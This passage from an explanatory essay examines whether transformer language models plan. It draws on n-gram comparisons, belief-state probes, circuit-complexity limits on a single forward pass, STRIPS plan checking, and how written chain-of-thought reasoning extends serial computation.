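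Nguyen points out that a set with one rule per vocabulary token, each predicting its own token with certainty, would always agree with the model and tell us nothing. He therefore also measured the distance between the closest rule's probabilities and the model's, which runs from 0 for identical predictions to 1 for predictions with no token in common. It fell from 0.74 with one token of context to 0.27 with seven, so the better agreement is not just a product of having more rules. Even with seven tokens, the closest rule put about a quarter of the probability on different tokens than the model did.

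In the corridor puzzle, the last seven tokens might name the goal and the start, but they could not include the whole map, so no fixed rule of that length could reliably give the right first step in new buildings. But in any one building, one rule may well favour room 4 and another room 7, and whichever agreed with the model would count as a match. A network that had traced the route could therefore score as well on this measure as one that had guessed.

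### Longer contexts and larger models

*Infini-gram* (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2024) removed the limit on n-gram length. Its method finds the longest ending of the prompt that occurs in a collection of text and counts which tokens follow it there. Using 360 billion tokens, it gave the actual next token more than half the probability in 47% of cases, compared with 29% for a 5-gram model. When it could match at least 15 tokens of the prompt, the figure rose above 75%.

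These percentages measure agreement with human writing, so they are not comparable with Nguyen's. Liu and colleagues also found evidence that a trained network differs from a table of its training text. GPT-J, an open model with about 6 billion weights, was trained on the same text that supplied the counts. Mixing the counts into its probabilities still lowered its *perplexity*, roughly the number of equally likely tokens it is choosing between, from 6.51 to 5.85. The mixture worked less well for generating text. In preliminary trials, the counts sometimes produced a completely irrelevant token, and the text then went off topic.

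More recent work covers a wider range of sizes, mostly with Pythia, a family of open models trained on one public collection of text. *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* (Izzo, 2026) compared the predictions of Pythia models of 70 million to 12 billion weights with exact counts from their training data. Izzo used no backoff, so every test context had to occur in the training text. On a sample balanced between common and rare contexts of various lengths, predictions matched the counts almost perfectly for 20% of contexts, and agreement generally increased with model size. The best matches were mostly templates and stock pieces of code.

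The worst matches included many contexts that occur only once or twice. For these, the table gives all the probability to the one or two continuations that followed, while the model reasonably gives some to others. Izzo estimates that at least 99% of contexts in a random sample would be this rare, which is why the sample had to be balanced. The match was also poor for some very common contexts with many possible continuations, which is harder to explain.

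Jacobs and Grobol (2026), in *On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction*, found that the correlation between Pythia's predictions and 5-gram scores fell from 0.57 for the model with 70 million weights to 0.44 for the one with 2.8 billion. This may be compatible with Izzo's seemingly opposite result, because Izzo's counts use the whole context, which can be much longer than the four tokens a 5-gram uses. Larger models may depend less on the last few words and more on earlier ones.

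In *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) studied more than 1,400 versions of models saved during training. They tried to predict the logarithm of the probability a model gives a word from the word's frequency, its 5-gram probability and its similarity in meaning to the words before it. Early in training, these measures accounted for up to 98% of the variation. That share then fell, though it stayed above half. It fell most in the largest Pythia models, when they were already outperforming the smaller ones on standard tests. Michaelov and colleagues think the large models' predictions had come to reflect more complex cues.

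Nobody seems to have published a comparison of this kind for a model near the current frontier. The Pythia models are small by today's standards and were only pretrained, so it is unclear how far these results apply to chatbots and agents that were also trained with reinforcement learning.

### The tokens that matter

Most tokens in ordinary text don't depend on a plan. After "the United States of", the next word is very likely to be "America" whatever the writer is trying to achieve. Suppose a model answers the corridor puzzle in a polite reply of 50 tokens, one of which names the room to enter. A set of rules that matched the other 49 tokens would score 98% but miss the only one that required finding a route.

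A few tokens can account for most of the improvement from reinforcement learning. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) compared a base model with 4 billion weights, which solved 10.0% of problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, with a version trained further by reinforcement learning, which solved 19.3%. They then had the base model write the answers, but substituted the trained model's most probable token wherever it differed from the base model's. Replacing about 4% of tokens in this way raised the score to 18.4%, about 90% of the gain from the further training.

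In *Sparse but Critical*, the Qwen Pilot Team (2026) also ran the experiment in reverse. Putting a small fraction of the base model's choices into the trained model's answers reduced the trained model's accuracy to the base model's level. Two models can therefore agree on almost every choice and still differ greatly in accuracy.

This analogy is limited because the base model is a neural network, not an n-gram table, and it wrote the other 96% of each answer with whatever abilities it had. Each borrowed token also became part of the text the base model continued from, so a substitution could affect later tokens. The decisive tokens also need not express plans. *Reasoning Can Be Restored by Correcting a Few Decision Tokens* (2026) describes them as early "planning commitments", but Zhang and colleagues recovered 35% of the gain just by making the base model start with "Alright", which may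 prompt a more careful style of answer but contains no plan for solving the problem.

It is also unclear why n-gram rules fail to match some of the model's predictions. Some of the mismatch is probably noise. When Nguyen trained the same model five times with the data in different orders, the predictions that varied most between runs also tended to be furthest from any rule. A better test for goals would be to change the goal in a prompt, find the tokens whose probabilities change, and measure n-gram agreement on those tokens alone.

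### Belief states

N-gram comparisons cover only a model's output. A network may also track information that doesn't affect its next-token prediction but will affect later ones. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, tested this with *hidden Markov models*, such as the even process, which emit tokens as they move between states that an observer can't see.

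One of their simplest processes prints a 0, then a 1, then a random digit, and repeats. An observer who starts reading at an unknown point must infer the process's position in this cycle. The observer's *belief state* is the probability of each position, given the digits so far. At the start, each position has probability 1/3. Suppose the first digit is 1. The random digit is 1 only half the time, so the probability is 2/3 that this was the fixed 1 and 1/3 that it was the random digit. If the next digit is also 1, the first must have been the fixed 1, because a random digit is always followed by 0. The observer then knows the position exactly.

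In matrix form, if the row vector η is the present belief and T⁽ˣ⁾ holds the probabilities of printing *x* while moving from each state to each other state, the new belief is

η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾**1**)

where **1** is a column of ones, so that the division makes the probabilities add up to one.

Beliefs can differ even when the next-token probabilities are the same. If the observer has read only "01", the random digit must come next, so 0 and 1 are equally likely, and the digit after that is certain to be 0. After only "10", the next digit is also equally likely to be 0 or 1, but the one after that is 1 with probability 3/4. A table of next-token counts has identical rows for the two contexts, though counts of longer continuations would show the difference.

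Shai and colleagues trained small transformers on the output of such processes. To look for belief states inside them, they fitted a linear regression from the network's vectors to the ideal observer's beliefs. For a process with three states, the ideal beliefs form a fractal inside a triangle, and the regression recovered the same fractal from vectors of 64 numbers. It still worked when they fitted it on 20% of the data and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, the pattern collapsed to a point, so the regression had not imposed the shape.

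Another process prints two random bits and then a third that records whether they differ. It has 36 distinct belief states, many with the same next-token probabilities. Distances between the belief states read from the transformer correlated strongly with distances between the true belief states (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit), but much less with distances between next-token predictions (R² = 0.31). The network therefore kept distinctions that aren't needed to predict the next token. The full set of belief states appeared only when the researchers combined all the layers.

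This is good evidence that training on next-token prediction can produce more than a table of next tokens. However, the processes had only three to five states and two or three tokens, and Shai and colleagues did not test whether the networks used the beliefs to make predictions. They may not have, since OLMo-2-1B held a similar estimate without using it.

*Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (Jerpelea, 2026) moved the test closer to ordinary language. A language model wrote text while Jerpelea shifted its internal vectors in one of eight directions, switching to a neighbouring direction on a ring about every 20 tokens. Jerpelea then trained a new transformer with 110 million weights on the text alone. A probe of this transformer identified the active direction for 58% of tokens, compared with 76% for an ideal observer and 12.5% for random guessing. The fit to the ideal observer's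 beliefs was only moderate (R² = 0.49). A control network reached 0.41 after training on text in which the directions switched at random instead of moving round the ring. Most of the fit therefore came from recognising the current direction rather than from knowing which was likely to come next.

A belief state describes the current state of a process, while a goal representation specifies the state it should reach. When a model continues someone's directions to the station, its belief state may include an estimate of the destination, but the belief-state experiments did not test whether such an estimate affects what the model writes.

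## What one forward pass can and cannot compute

A transformer can check a very long plan in one forward pass, and it can find a route whose length is exponential in the number of layers. It probably cannot find routes of every length, because the number of layers is fixed, but that conclusion depends on an unproved conjecture about circuits.

### The fixed-work argument

*LLMs and computation complexity*, a post on LessWrong, compares two incomplete sentences. One ends with "the United States of", and the other must be completed with the result of applying SHA-1, a function that scrambles data, to the string "abc123" 500 times. A language model does the same amount of work for both. The post concludes that no language model could complete the second, because otherwise constant time would be enough to solve every problem.

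This doesn't follow, because a fixed amount of work can be a large amount. A commenter pointed out that a big enough network could contain a SHA-1 circuit repeated 500 times, which would work for short strings and fail only beyond some length. The post's author agreed, and compared this to being able to multiply numbers up to 20 in one step but having to write out the working for larger ones. Another commenter noted that a person with limited time to think also does a limited amount of work.

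The post is also wrong to count total operations rather than the steps that must happen in sequence. In its test, GPT-4 multiplied a 3×3 matrix by itself correctly when it wrote out the steps and incorrectly when it didn't. The post attributes this to the task taking about *n*³ operations while the model does only about *n*². But a 3×3 matrix needs only 27 multiplications, and a large model performs billions in each forward pass. None of the 27 depends on another, so a network can do them all at once. GPT-4's mistake probably reflects what it had learned, not a shortage of computation.

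SHA-1 is difficult for a different reason. Each of its 80 rounds starts from the result of the one before, so applying it 500 times takes 40,000 serial steps, and nobody knows how to skip them. The number of layers would limit a hundred-layer network long before the number of multiplications did.

### Transformers as shallow circuits

Theorists make the argument precise by comparing transformers with *circuits*. A circuit is a network of gates that each take in zeros and ones and output a zero or a one. Its depth is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output, which is also the number of serial steps it needs.

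TC0 is the class of yes-or-no problems that circuits of constant depth and polynomial size can solve using AND, OR, NOT and *majority* gates. A majority gate outputs 1 if more than half of its inputs are 1. Constant depth means that the same limit on depth applies to every input length, whether ten bits or a million. Polynomial size means that the number of gates grows no faster than some fixed power of the input length *n*, such as *n*³.

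The central result, from Kolaitis and Sengupta, is that every yes-or-no question a transformer can answer in one pass is in TC0, provided that the transformer has a fixed number of layers and the number of bits in each of its numbers grows only with the logarithm of the input length. The same limit applies to choosing a token from a fixed vocabulary, because that amounts to answering a fixed number of yes-or-no questions.

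The proof replaces each part of the network with a small circuit. Computing one attention score takes a few multiplications and additions, and circuits can compute the scores for all pairs of positions in parallel. Averaging *n* vectors is harder because it requires adding *n* numbers, and the circuit needs majority gates to do this. The feed-forward step also runs in parallel. Each layer therefore becomes a constant-depth circuit, and so does a stack of a fixed number of layers.

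The result holds for softmax attention, which real models use, and for an idealised kind that averages over the highest-scoring positions. If each position can attend to only one other, the transformer is limited to a weaker class, AC0, whose circuits have no majority gates.

Precision matters because a position that attends equally to *n* tokens gives each a weight of 1/*n*. With a fixed number of bits, 1/*n* rounds to zero when *n* is large enough, and the transformer can again compute only functions in AC0. About log₂ *n* bits are enough to avoid this, or about 18 bits for 256,000 tokens. Unlimited precision could make transformers considerably more powerful, but no computer has it.

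Despite its constant depth, TC0 includes sorting, multiplying long numbers, multiplying two matrices, and deciding whether the number of 1s in a string is even. Kolaitis and Sengupta report that transformers can solve everything in TC0 if their hidden states may grow polynomially with the input. A sceptic who claims that one pass cannot solve a planning problem at every input length therefore has to show that the problem lies outside TC0.

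### A ladder of planning problems

Complexity theorists arrange problems in classes according to the resources they require. In the table, each class contains all the classes above it.

| Class | What a solver may use | A planning problem at this level | Can a fixed number of layers handle every length? |
|---|---|---|---|
| TC0 | Constant depth, with majority gates | Looking up the next action in a stored policy, or checking a STRIPS plan without conditional effects | Yes |
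| NC1 | Gates with two inputs, and depth that grows with the logarithm of the input length | Tracking a ball through shuffles of five cups | Only if TC0 = NC1 |
| L | Enough memory for a fixed number of positions in the input | Deciding whether two-way corridors connect two rooms | Only if TC0 = L |
| NL | The same memory, plus the ability to guess correctly | Deciding whether one-way corridors lead from one room to another | Only if TC0 = NL |
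| P | Polynomial time | Deciding whether a plan exists when actions only add facts and never need a fact to be false | Only if TC0 = P |
| PSPACE | Polynomial memory and unlimited time | Deciding whether any STRIPS plan exists | No |

The problems from NC1 downwards are *complete* for their classes, meaning that every other problem in the class can be turned into them by a simple translation. So if a fixed number of layers could solve the one-way corridor problem at every length, TC0 would contain all of NL. Most theorists don't believe this, but Kolaitis and Sengupta note that even TC0 = P has not been ruled out. Only the impossibility in the last row has been proved.

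The top row is easy because attention is a look-up mechanism. If the prompt pairs situations with actions, attention uses the present situation as the query and the listed situations as keys, and copies out the matching action. Working out where the policy leads after 16 actions is harder, because each look-up depends on the result of the one before.

### Checking a plan

STRIPS is a 1971 language for describing planning problems. It represents a state as the set of facts that are true, and an action by the facts it requires, makes true and makes false. For example, going from room 1 to room 4 requires the fact "in room 1", makes "in room 4" true and makes "in room 1" false. A *conditional effect* of an action depends on the state in which the action is taken. Pressing a light switch, for instance, turns the lamp on if it was off and off if it was on.

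If a plan's actions have no conditional effects, a checker can test every requirement of every action at the same time. Each action has the same effects in every state, so whether a fact is true depends only on the last action that affected it. The checker doesn't have to follow the plan from state to state, which would take as many serial steps as the plan has actions.

In the plan 1→4, 4→9, the second move requires the fact "in room 4". The last action to affect that fact was the first move, which made it true. The plan 1→7, 4→9 is faulty because no action makes "in room 4" true before the second move.

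Núñez-Molina, Gómez and Geffner (2025), in *From Next Token Prediction to (STRIPS) World Models*, turned this test into a one-layer transformer with one attention head for each fact. For a given fact, the score *s*(*i*, *j*) is 1 if action *i* requires the fact and the earlier action *j* affects it, and 0 otherwise. *Stick-breaking attention* turns the scores into weights:

w(i, j) = s(i, j) × (1 − s(i, j+1)) × … × (1 − s(i, i−1))

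If an action after *j* also affects the fact, one of the factors is zero, so all the weight goes to the most recent action that affects the fact. The head then outputs 1 if that action made the fact false, which means action *i* is impossible. Núñez-Molina and colleagues prove that the layer correctly classifies action sequences of any length. Their test leaves out the starting state and the goal, but it can cover both if the starting state is treated as a first action and the goal as the requirements of a last one.

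One layer of idealised attention is enough to check whether a plan is valid when the list of facts is fixed. A plan is valid if, for every fact that an action requires, some earlier action made it true and no action in between made it false. Circuits can check plans even when the list of facts grows, because a few levels of AND and OR gates can test all combinations of actions and facts in parallel.

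Research on formal languages supports the same conclusion. Núñez-Molina and colleagues cite *On the Expressive Power of Planning Formalisms in Conjunction with LTL* (Lin and Bercher, 2022) for the result that the valid plans of a STRIPS problem form a *star-free* language. Whether a string belongs to such a language can depend on the order of its symbols, but not on a repeating count, such as whether a symbol appears an odd or even number of times. Kolaitis and Sengupta report that transformers in which each position attends to only one earlier position recognise exactly the star-free languages.

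In *Assessing the Expressivity of Planning Formalisms through the Comparison to Formal Languages*, Höller, Behnke and colleagues (2016) prove that in STRIPS without conditional effects, performing an action twice in a row leaves the same state as performing it once. A single action can therefore toggle a lamp only if it has conditional effects. Checking a plan that contains such actions may require working out whether a switch was pressed an odd or even number of times.

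Sarrof, Du and colleagues (2026), in *On the Ability of Transformers to Verify Plans*, use this connection with odd and even counts to argue that transformers trained on short plans won't learn to check longer ones when the actions have conditional effects. Their argument concerns learnability and doesn't show that constant depth is insufficient. One transformer layer can tell odd from even, because attention can add up the switch presses and the feed-forward step can check whether the total is odd.

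Conditional effects can also describe a shuffle of cups, such as "if the ball is under cup 1, it moves to cup 3, and if it is under cup 3, it moves to cup 5". Checking a plan made of such actions is as hard as tracking the ball, and constant depth is probably not enough here.

### Shortcuts to automata

*Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2022) proves that a transformer can track a ball under five shuffled cups with far fewer layers than there are shuffles, even though the task looks serial because where the ball goes next depends on where it is now.

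The method combines the shuffles before following the ball. A network can combine two consecutive shuffles into a single rearrangement of the cups without knowing where the ball is. Repeating this reduces sixteen shuffles to eight rearrangements, then four, two, and one. After these four rounds, one look-up gives the ball's final position. Liu and colleagues show that the same method works for every finite automaton, so the number of layers need only grow with the logarithm of the number of steps.

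Some automata need even less depth. Krohn and Rhodes proved in 1965 that every finite automaton can be broken into simple components. For automata that algebraists call *solvable*, the components are cyclic counters and memories that an input can reset, and one layer can handle either. Liu and colleagues use this to build constant-depth transformers for all solvable automata.

A fixed number of layers can track the ball through any number of shuffles of four cups, because those shuffles form a solvable group. Shuffles of five cups do not, and a fixed number of layers can track them at every sequence length only if TC0 = NC1. Even for four cups, the constant-depth method may be impractical because its width can grow exponentially with the number of states. Combining shuffles in pairs takes more layers as the sequence gets longer but keeps the network much narrower.

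Liu and colleagues found a shortcut that needs only two layers to track a walker in a row of cells with a wall at each end, for any number of cells and moves. A move into a wall has no effect, so subtracting left moves from right moves can give the wrong position. In a row of three cells, a walker who starts at cell 1 and moves right three times and then left once ends at cell 2, but subtraction would give cell 3. The network instead finds the last time the walker was at a wall and counts from there. The construction uses a slightly non-standard way of combining values. Networks can learn shortcuts like these through training, but the learned versions often fail on longer sequences.

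Liu and colleagues used simplified transformers, and their general construction needs different weights for each input length. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) proves a similar result for a more realistic architecture. In this result, one set of weights works at every length if the network repeats a block of layers more times as the input grows.

Merrill and Sabharwal also show that an ordinary transformer with 4⌈log₂ *n*⌉ + 5 layers can track any fixed finite automaton over up to *n* symbols, where the brackets mean rounding up. By this formula, 32 layers can handle 64 symbols and 80 layers about 262,000. Their introduction gives higher limits of 107 and 440,000, apparently because they did not round up.

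### Finding a route by doubling

In the corridor puzzle with branches 16 corridors long, a solver who traces one corridor per round needs 16 rounds to get from the goal back to the start. Doubling the known distance each round reduces this to four.

In these star-shaped maps, only one corridor leads into each room apart from the start. A network can therefore store, for each room, a pointer to the room before it. The rooms next to the start point to themselves. In each round, the network replaces every pointer with the pointer stored at the room it leads to. A pointer that reaches back one room at first reaches back two after one round, then four, eight and sixteen, unless it stops earlier at a room next to the start. After four rounds, the goal's pointer gives the first room to enter on the way to the goal.

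Each round is the kind of look-up that attention does well. Ma and Sojoudi's look-ahead limit also roughly doubles with each extra layer.

One pointer per room is not enough when several corridors can lead into a room. Merrill and Sabharwal handle this general case by recording, for every pair of rooms, whether a route of at most a certain length connects them. If B_ℓ(*i*, *j*) means that a route of at most 2^ℓ corridors leads from room *i* to room *j*, then:

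B_ℓ₊₁(i, j) is true if B_ℓ(i, k) and B_ℓ(k, j) are both true for some room k

A route of up to 16 corridors can be split into two routes of up to eight corridors that meet at a middle room. For a building with *n* rooms, the construction takes 18 + 2⌈log₂ *n*⌉ layers, so doubling the number of rooms adds two layers. A network with 32 layers could handle 128 rooms, and one with 80 layers could handle about 2.1 billion.

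These figures are less impressive than they sound, because the method saves serial steps by doing much more work in parallel. The input must include *n*³ filler tokens, one for each combination of a start, a middle room and an end. For 128 rooms that is about 2.1 million tokens. A context window of 256,000 tokens fits only 63 rooms, so in this construction the window limits the number of rooms well before the number of layers does. Some of the attention heads also attend to later positions, which the heads of text-generating models cannot do.

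Making a transformer wider is a poor substitute for making it deeper. Merrill and Sabharwal show that a transformer with a fixed number of layers stays within TC0 even if its width grows polynomially with the input length. They also trained networks to track rearrangements of five objects. A network needed about 4.8 more layers to handle sequences twice as long, whereas doubling the width of a six-layer network let it handle only about seven more steps.

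### Deciding whether any plan exists

The corridor puzzle lists every room, but a STRIPS problem lists only facts and actions, so a short description can define a very large number of states. With 20 facts there can be 2^20 states, or about a million, and the shortest plan may have to pass through most of them.

Bylander (1994) proved in *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning* that deciding whether such a plan exists is PSPACE-complete. To show that polynomial memory is enough, Bylander split the plan at a middle state. A plan of at most *N* actions exists if some middle state can be reached from the start in *N*/2 actions and the goal can be reached from that state in another *N*/2. A solver can try every middle state and split each half again in the same way. This can take an extremely long time, but the solver needs to remember only about log₂ *N* states at once.

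Bylander showed that the problem is as hard as any in PSPACE by translating the steps of an arbitrary computer with polynomial memory into STRIPS actions, so that a plan exists exactly when the computer accepts its input. The problem stays this hard even if each action has only two requirements and two effects.

By a standard theorem, polynomial memory can solve problems that logarithmic memory cannot, so L is smaller than PSPACE. Deciding whether a STRIPS problem has a plan is PSPACE-complete, while the TC0 circuits that simulate transformers fall within L. Therefore, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can decide in one pass whether a plan exists for STRIPS problems of every size. This is the only impossibility result on the ladder that doesn't depend on a conjecture.

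The same result limits every other planner. If P differs from PSPACE, as most theorists believe, no computer program can solve all large STRIPS problems in a reasonable time, and presumably no person can either. Bylander observed that intelligent creatures don't have time for intractable computations, and so looked for restricted problems that are easy.

One such problem is a slightly modified version of stacking blocks. A planner can put every block on the table and then build the required stacks from the bottom up, though the plan may be longer than necessary. Planning is also easier if actions only add facts and never require a fact to be false, since the planner can keep applying every possible action until nothing new becomes true. This procedure takes polynomial time but may need many serial steps. Planning of this kind is essentially the problem of drawing conclusions from rules of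 the form "if A and B, then C", and Merrill and Sabharwal note that even transformers whose depth grows with the logarithm of the input length probably can't solve that problem.

### Growing inputs and actual prompts

The TC0 bound and the proof that language models are finite-state machines rest on opposite assumptions about input length. The finite-state proof requires a fixed context window, whereas the TC0 bound applies as the input grows without limit and the number of layers stays the same.

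If the context window is fixed, only finitely many inputs fit in it, so a wide enough shallow network could in principle store a table of the answers to any problem, even STRIPS planning. An impossibility result about growing inputs therefore shows that a given transformer design must fail at some length, but not that it fails at a length anyone will use. The finite-state proof applies to real models as they are, but it does not distinguish easy problems from hard ones.

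Neither result settles whether a particular model can solve a particular puzzle. That requires comparing the number of serial steps the puzzle needs with the model's number of layers. A route of 16 corridors takes four rounds of doubling, or 16 rounds by the slow method, so a model with 80 layers probably has enough depth for either. It doesn't have enough for 40,000 rounds of SHA-1 unless someone finds a shortcut.

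Also, the impossibility results rule out only networks that get every input right. A model that fails on one building in a million doesn't solve the problem in this sense, but it would navigate well. Conversely, a problem in TC0 may still need more layers or width than a given model has. All these limits apply to a single forward pass, but a model that writes out intermediate steps can run many passes.

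### Which outputs a prompt can produce

The number of possible prompts also limits how many different outputs a model can produce. If software always picks the most probable token, each prompt leads to exactly one output. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 2.5 billion two-token prompts and 125 trillion three-token sequences, so two-token prompts can produce at most one in 50,000 of the possible three-token outputs.

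Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues (2026), in *How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?*, extend this argument to prompts made of arbitrary vectors, which can carry far more information than ordinary tokens. Suppose each vector has *d* numbers between −*r* and *r*, and the network cannot distinguish numbers closer together than ε. A prompt of *m* vectors can then lead to at most

(1 + 2r/ε)^(dm)

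different outputs. With a vocabulary of *V* tokens, there are *V*^n sequences of length *n*. The longest length at which every sequence could still be reachable therefore grows only in proportion to the length of the prompt. Beyond it, the reachable share shrinks exponentially. Random sampling doesn't avoid the limit entirely, because a model can't produce an unreachable sequence with a probability above one half.

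To test this, Meyer and colleagues kept the weights of small open models fixed and searched for vectors that made each model reproduce a chosen text exactly. With a given number of vectors, the search nearly always succeeded up to a certain length limit, then quickly began to fail beyond it. In Qwen-2.5-1.5B, this limit grew almost perfectly in proportion to the number of vectors (R² = 0.999 for passages from books). The limit was higher for passages from books than for random strings, probably because the model can predict much of ordinary text without help from the vectors.

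The simplest version of the theoretical limit was 8 to 20 times higher than the lengths the models achieved, and the most refined version was 5 to 11 times higher. This is fairly close for a calculation that ignores nearly everything about how the network works. However, a failed search doesn't prove that no suitable vectors exist.

Meyer and colleagues also argue that a transformer has a finite number of possible outputs however long the prompt is. This argument relies on the stronger assumption that the network cannot distinguish two prompts if the overall distributions of their vectors are similar enough, even when the prompts differ greatly in length. As evidence, they trained models to copy random strings of up to 50 tokens and found that accuracy fell abruptly on longer ones. But accuracy may have fallen because the models had not learned a method that works beyond the lengths they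 saw in training.

These limits are a greater obstacle to reproducing random strings than to planning. A random string of 1,000 tokens has no shorter description, so the prompt has to supply nearly all of its information. The best route through a building follows from the map and the goal, which are already in the prompt, and the hard part is working out the route.

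## What written reasoning adds

A model that writes out intermediate steps can do more serial computation than fits in one forward pass. If the text can be any length, a transformer can in principle run any program, writing roughly one token per program step.

In the corridor puzzle with branches 16 corridors long, the model can work back from the goal, printing each room it reaches. In the first pass, attention finds the corridor that ends at the goal, and the model prints the room where that corridor starts. The second pass does the same for the room just printed, and the fifteenth prints the room next to the start, which is the answer. Each pass needs one or two look-ups, so a network with very few layers can trace a route of any length that fits in its context window. Read in reverse, the printed rooms are a plan, because they lay out the later moves and determine the first one.

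In *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) describe printing a result as resetting its depth. Within a pass, results move up through the layers and cannot return from the last layer to the first. A result printed as a token enters the next pass at the first layer, so the model can use all its layers to work on it again. If a model has *L* layers and prints *T* tokens, the longest possible sequence of dependent steps grows from about *L* to about *L* × *T*.

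This could let a model compute all 40,000 serial rounds of the repeated SHA-1 problem. SHA-1's state is 160 bits, which takes 11 tokens to write with a vocabulary of 50,000, so a model could record the state after every round in about 440,000 tokens.

### Simulating a machine one token at a time

The method works for any finite-state machine, including one that tracks a ball under five cups. Without written steps, a model with a fixed number of layers probably can't track the ball through every possible number of shuffles. Suppose the ball starts under the cup in place 2. The first shuffle swaps the cups in places 2 and 5. The second moves the cup in place 5 to place 1, the one in place 1 to place 3, and the one in place 3 to place 5. The third swaps the cups in places 1 and 4. The model writes the ball's new place after each shuffle, so it writes "5", then "1", then "4".

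Each pass needs the ball's present place and the next shuffle. The place is simply the last token written. Finding the right shuffle is harder, because the model has to know how many it has already dealt with. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, solve this by making attention count. If attention spreads its weight evenly over a start marker and *k* written tokens, and only the marker contributes a 1, the result is 1/(*k* + 1). Input tokens can compute their own positions as fractions in the same way. The network then has to find the input token whose fraction matches, so it turns each number *x* into a vector:

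φ(x) = (x, 1, −x, −1) / √(2x² + 2)

The product φ(*q*)·φ(*k*) is 1 if *q* = *k* and less than 1 otherwise, so the right shuffle gets the highest attention score. The feed-forward step then looks up where that shuffle sends the ball. For an input of *n* symbols, the simulation takes *n* + 1 tokens, and the last token is the verdict.

The margin for error is tiny. For positions 3 and 4 the product is about 0.997, but for positions 100 and 101 it is about 1 − 5 × 10⁻⁹, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to 1. The proof avoids this by letting the number of bits grow with the logarithm of the length. Real models usually receive position information directly and don't need to count this way, so the construction is better read as proof that suitable weights exist than as a guess about what trained models do.

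Merrill and Sabharwal extend the method to *Turing machines*, the standard theoretical model of a computer. A Turing machine has a head that moves along a tape one cell at a time. At each step, the head reads the symbol in its cell, and a fixed table of rules determines what it writes there, which internal state the machine enters and which way the head moves. A Turing machine can run any ordinary program, though more slowly than an ordinary computer.

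A language model can only add to its text, so it can't overwrite symbols as a Turing machine does on its tape. Instead, each token records a change: the symbol written, the new state and the direction of the move. This is like recording a chess game by its moves and working out the position when needed. Kolaitis and Sengupta break each pass into three parts. The network adds up all the moves so far to locate the head, finds the most recent time the head was in that cell, and reads off the symbol written then.

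For example, suppose the head starts at cell 1, writes a 1 and moves right, then writes a 0 and moves left. The two moves cancel, so the head is back at cell 1. It last visited that cell at the first step, when it wrote a 1, so it now reads a 1. If the head had never visited the cell, the network would treat it as blank or look up the original input. Simulating a machine for *t* steps takes *t* tokens, plus those needed to print the output.

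### What different numbers of tokens allow

The table gives the main results for an input of *n* tokens. A *regular language* is a set of strings that some finite-state machine can recognise.

| Written tokens | What a transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC0 |
| In proportion to log *n* | Only problems in L |
| In proportion to *n* | All regular languages, and nothing that takes much more than *n*² time |
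| Any polynomial in *n* | Exactly the problems in P |
| No limit | Anything a computer can solve |

The upper limits hold because an ordinary computer can simulate the model. Producing *t* tokens after a prompt of *n* tokens takes about *n* + *t* passes, each of which attends to at most *n* + *t* positions, so the total work is roughly (*n* + *t*)². Simulating a polynomial number of tokens therefore takes polynomial time. Conversely, the Turing machine construction turns any polynomial-time program into a chain of reasoning of polynomial length. Such programs include planners for problems where actions only add facts and never require a fact to be false.

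A chain of logarithmic length adds very little. Li and colleagues show that a model using fixed-point numbers stays within TC0 with such a chain, or within the weaker class AC0 if the number of bits is also fixed. With a vocabulary of two tokens, for example, there are only *n* possible chains of log₂ *n* tokens, where *n* is the input length. A shallow circuit can check all of them in parallel and select the one in which every token matches what the model would generate.

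Li and colleagues also prove that *T* tokens are enough to simulate any circuit with *T* gates. Each token is the output of one gate, and the network uses position information to determine which kind of gate comes next and which two earlier values to fetch. Their construction uses only a fixed number of bits per number, but it needs different weights for each input length. Merrill and Sabharwal use one set of weights for all lengths, but they assume idealised attention that averages over the highest-scoring positions and a slightly non-standard way of masking and normalising hidden states. Feng and colleagues had shown earlier in 2023 that a chain of thought lets a transformer solve an arithmetic problem that it probably cannot solve without one.

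Feeding a network's output back in is not enough by itself to extend what it can recognise. Ahvonen, Heiman and colleagues (2026), in *Encoder–Decoder Transformers*, study networks in which one part reads the prompt and another writes the output, with a fixed number of bits and no information about position. When such a network adds up many rounded numbers, further copies of the same number eventually stop changing the total, so it can tell how often each token occurs in the prompt only up to some limit. Without information about position, it also can't tell what order the tokens come in. Generating tokens doesn't help it recognise anything more, and if it never stops, it ends up repeating a loop in which no token occurs twice. Chatbots do receive information about position, so this result does not describe them.

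Li and colleagues also trained small transformers on four tasks, one of which was to combine rearrangements of five objects. Without a chain, accuracy on this task was mostly around 20%, no better than guessing one of five numbers. With a chain, even shallow networks learned it. To test whether the chain helped only by giving the networks more to learn from, the researchers trained other networks to predict the same intermediate results without receiving them as input. On the tasks thought to be serial, these networks did much worse than those that could read the earlier results, especially with few layers.

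### Dead ends

In most buildings, unlike in star-shaped maps, several corridors may lead into the same room, so a model working backward from the goal must be able to recover from a wrong choice. For example, a building might have corridors 1→2, 2→3, 1→5, 5→6, 6→9, 7→8 and 8→9, with the start at room 1 and the goal at room 9. Room 9 can be entered from rooms 6 and 8. If the model tries room 8 first, it reaches room 7, which no corridor enters. It then has to go back through room 8 to room 9 and try room 6. The full chain is 8, 7, 8, 9, 6, 5, 1, and the answer is room 5.

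Working forwards can also fail, because room 2 leads only to a dead end at room 3. In either direction, the text records the search. When the model returns to room 9, it can read in the text that it has tried room 8 and choose the next corridor on the list. Without the text, it would make the same choice every time it came back.

This procedure is *depth-first search*. It follows each corridor at most once in each direction, so it makes at most twice as many moves as there are corridors. In a building of 128 rooms with a corridor from every room to every other, that limit is about 32,500 moves. The doubling method needs about two million filler tokens here, but it finishes in a single pass. Depth-first search does much less work but takes far longer, because its moves must be made one after another.

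### How short a chain can be

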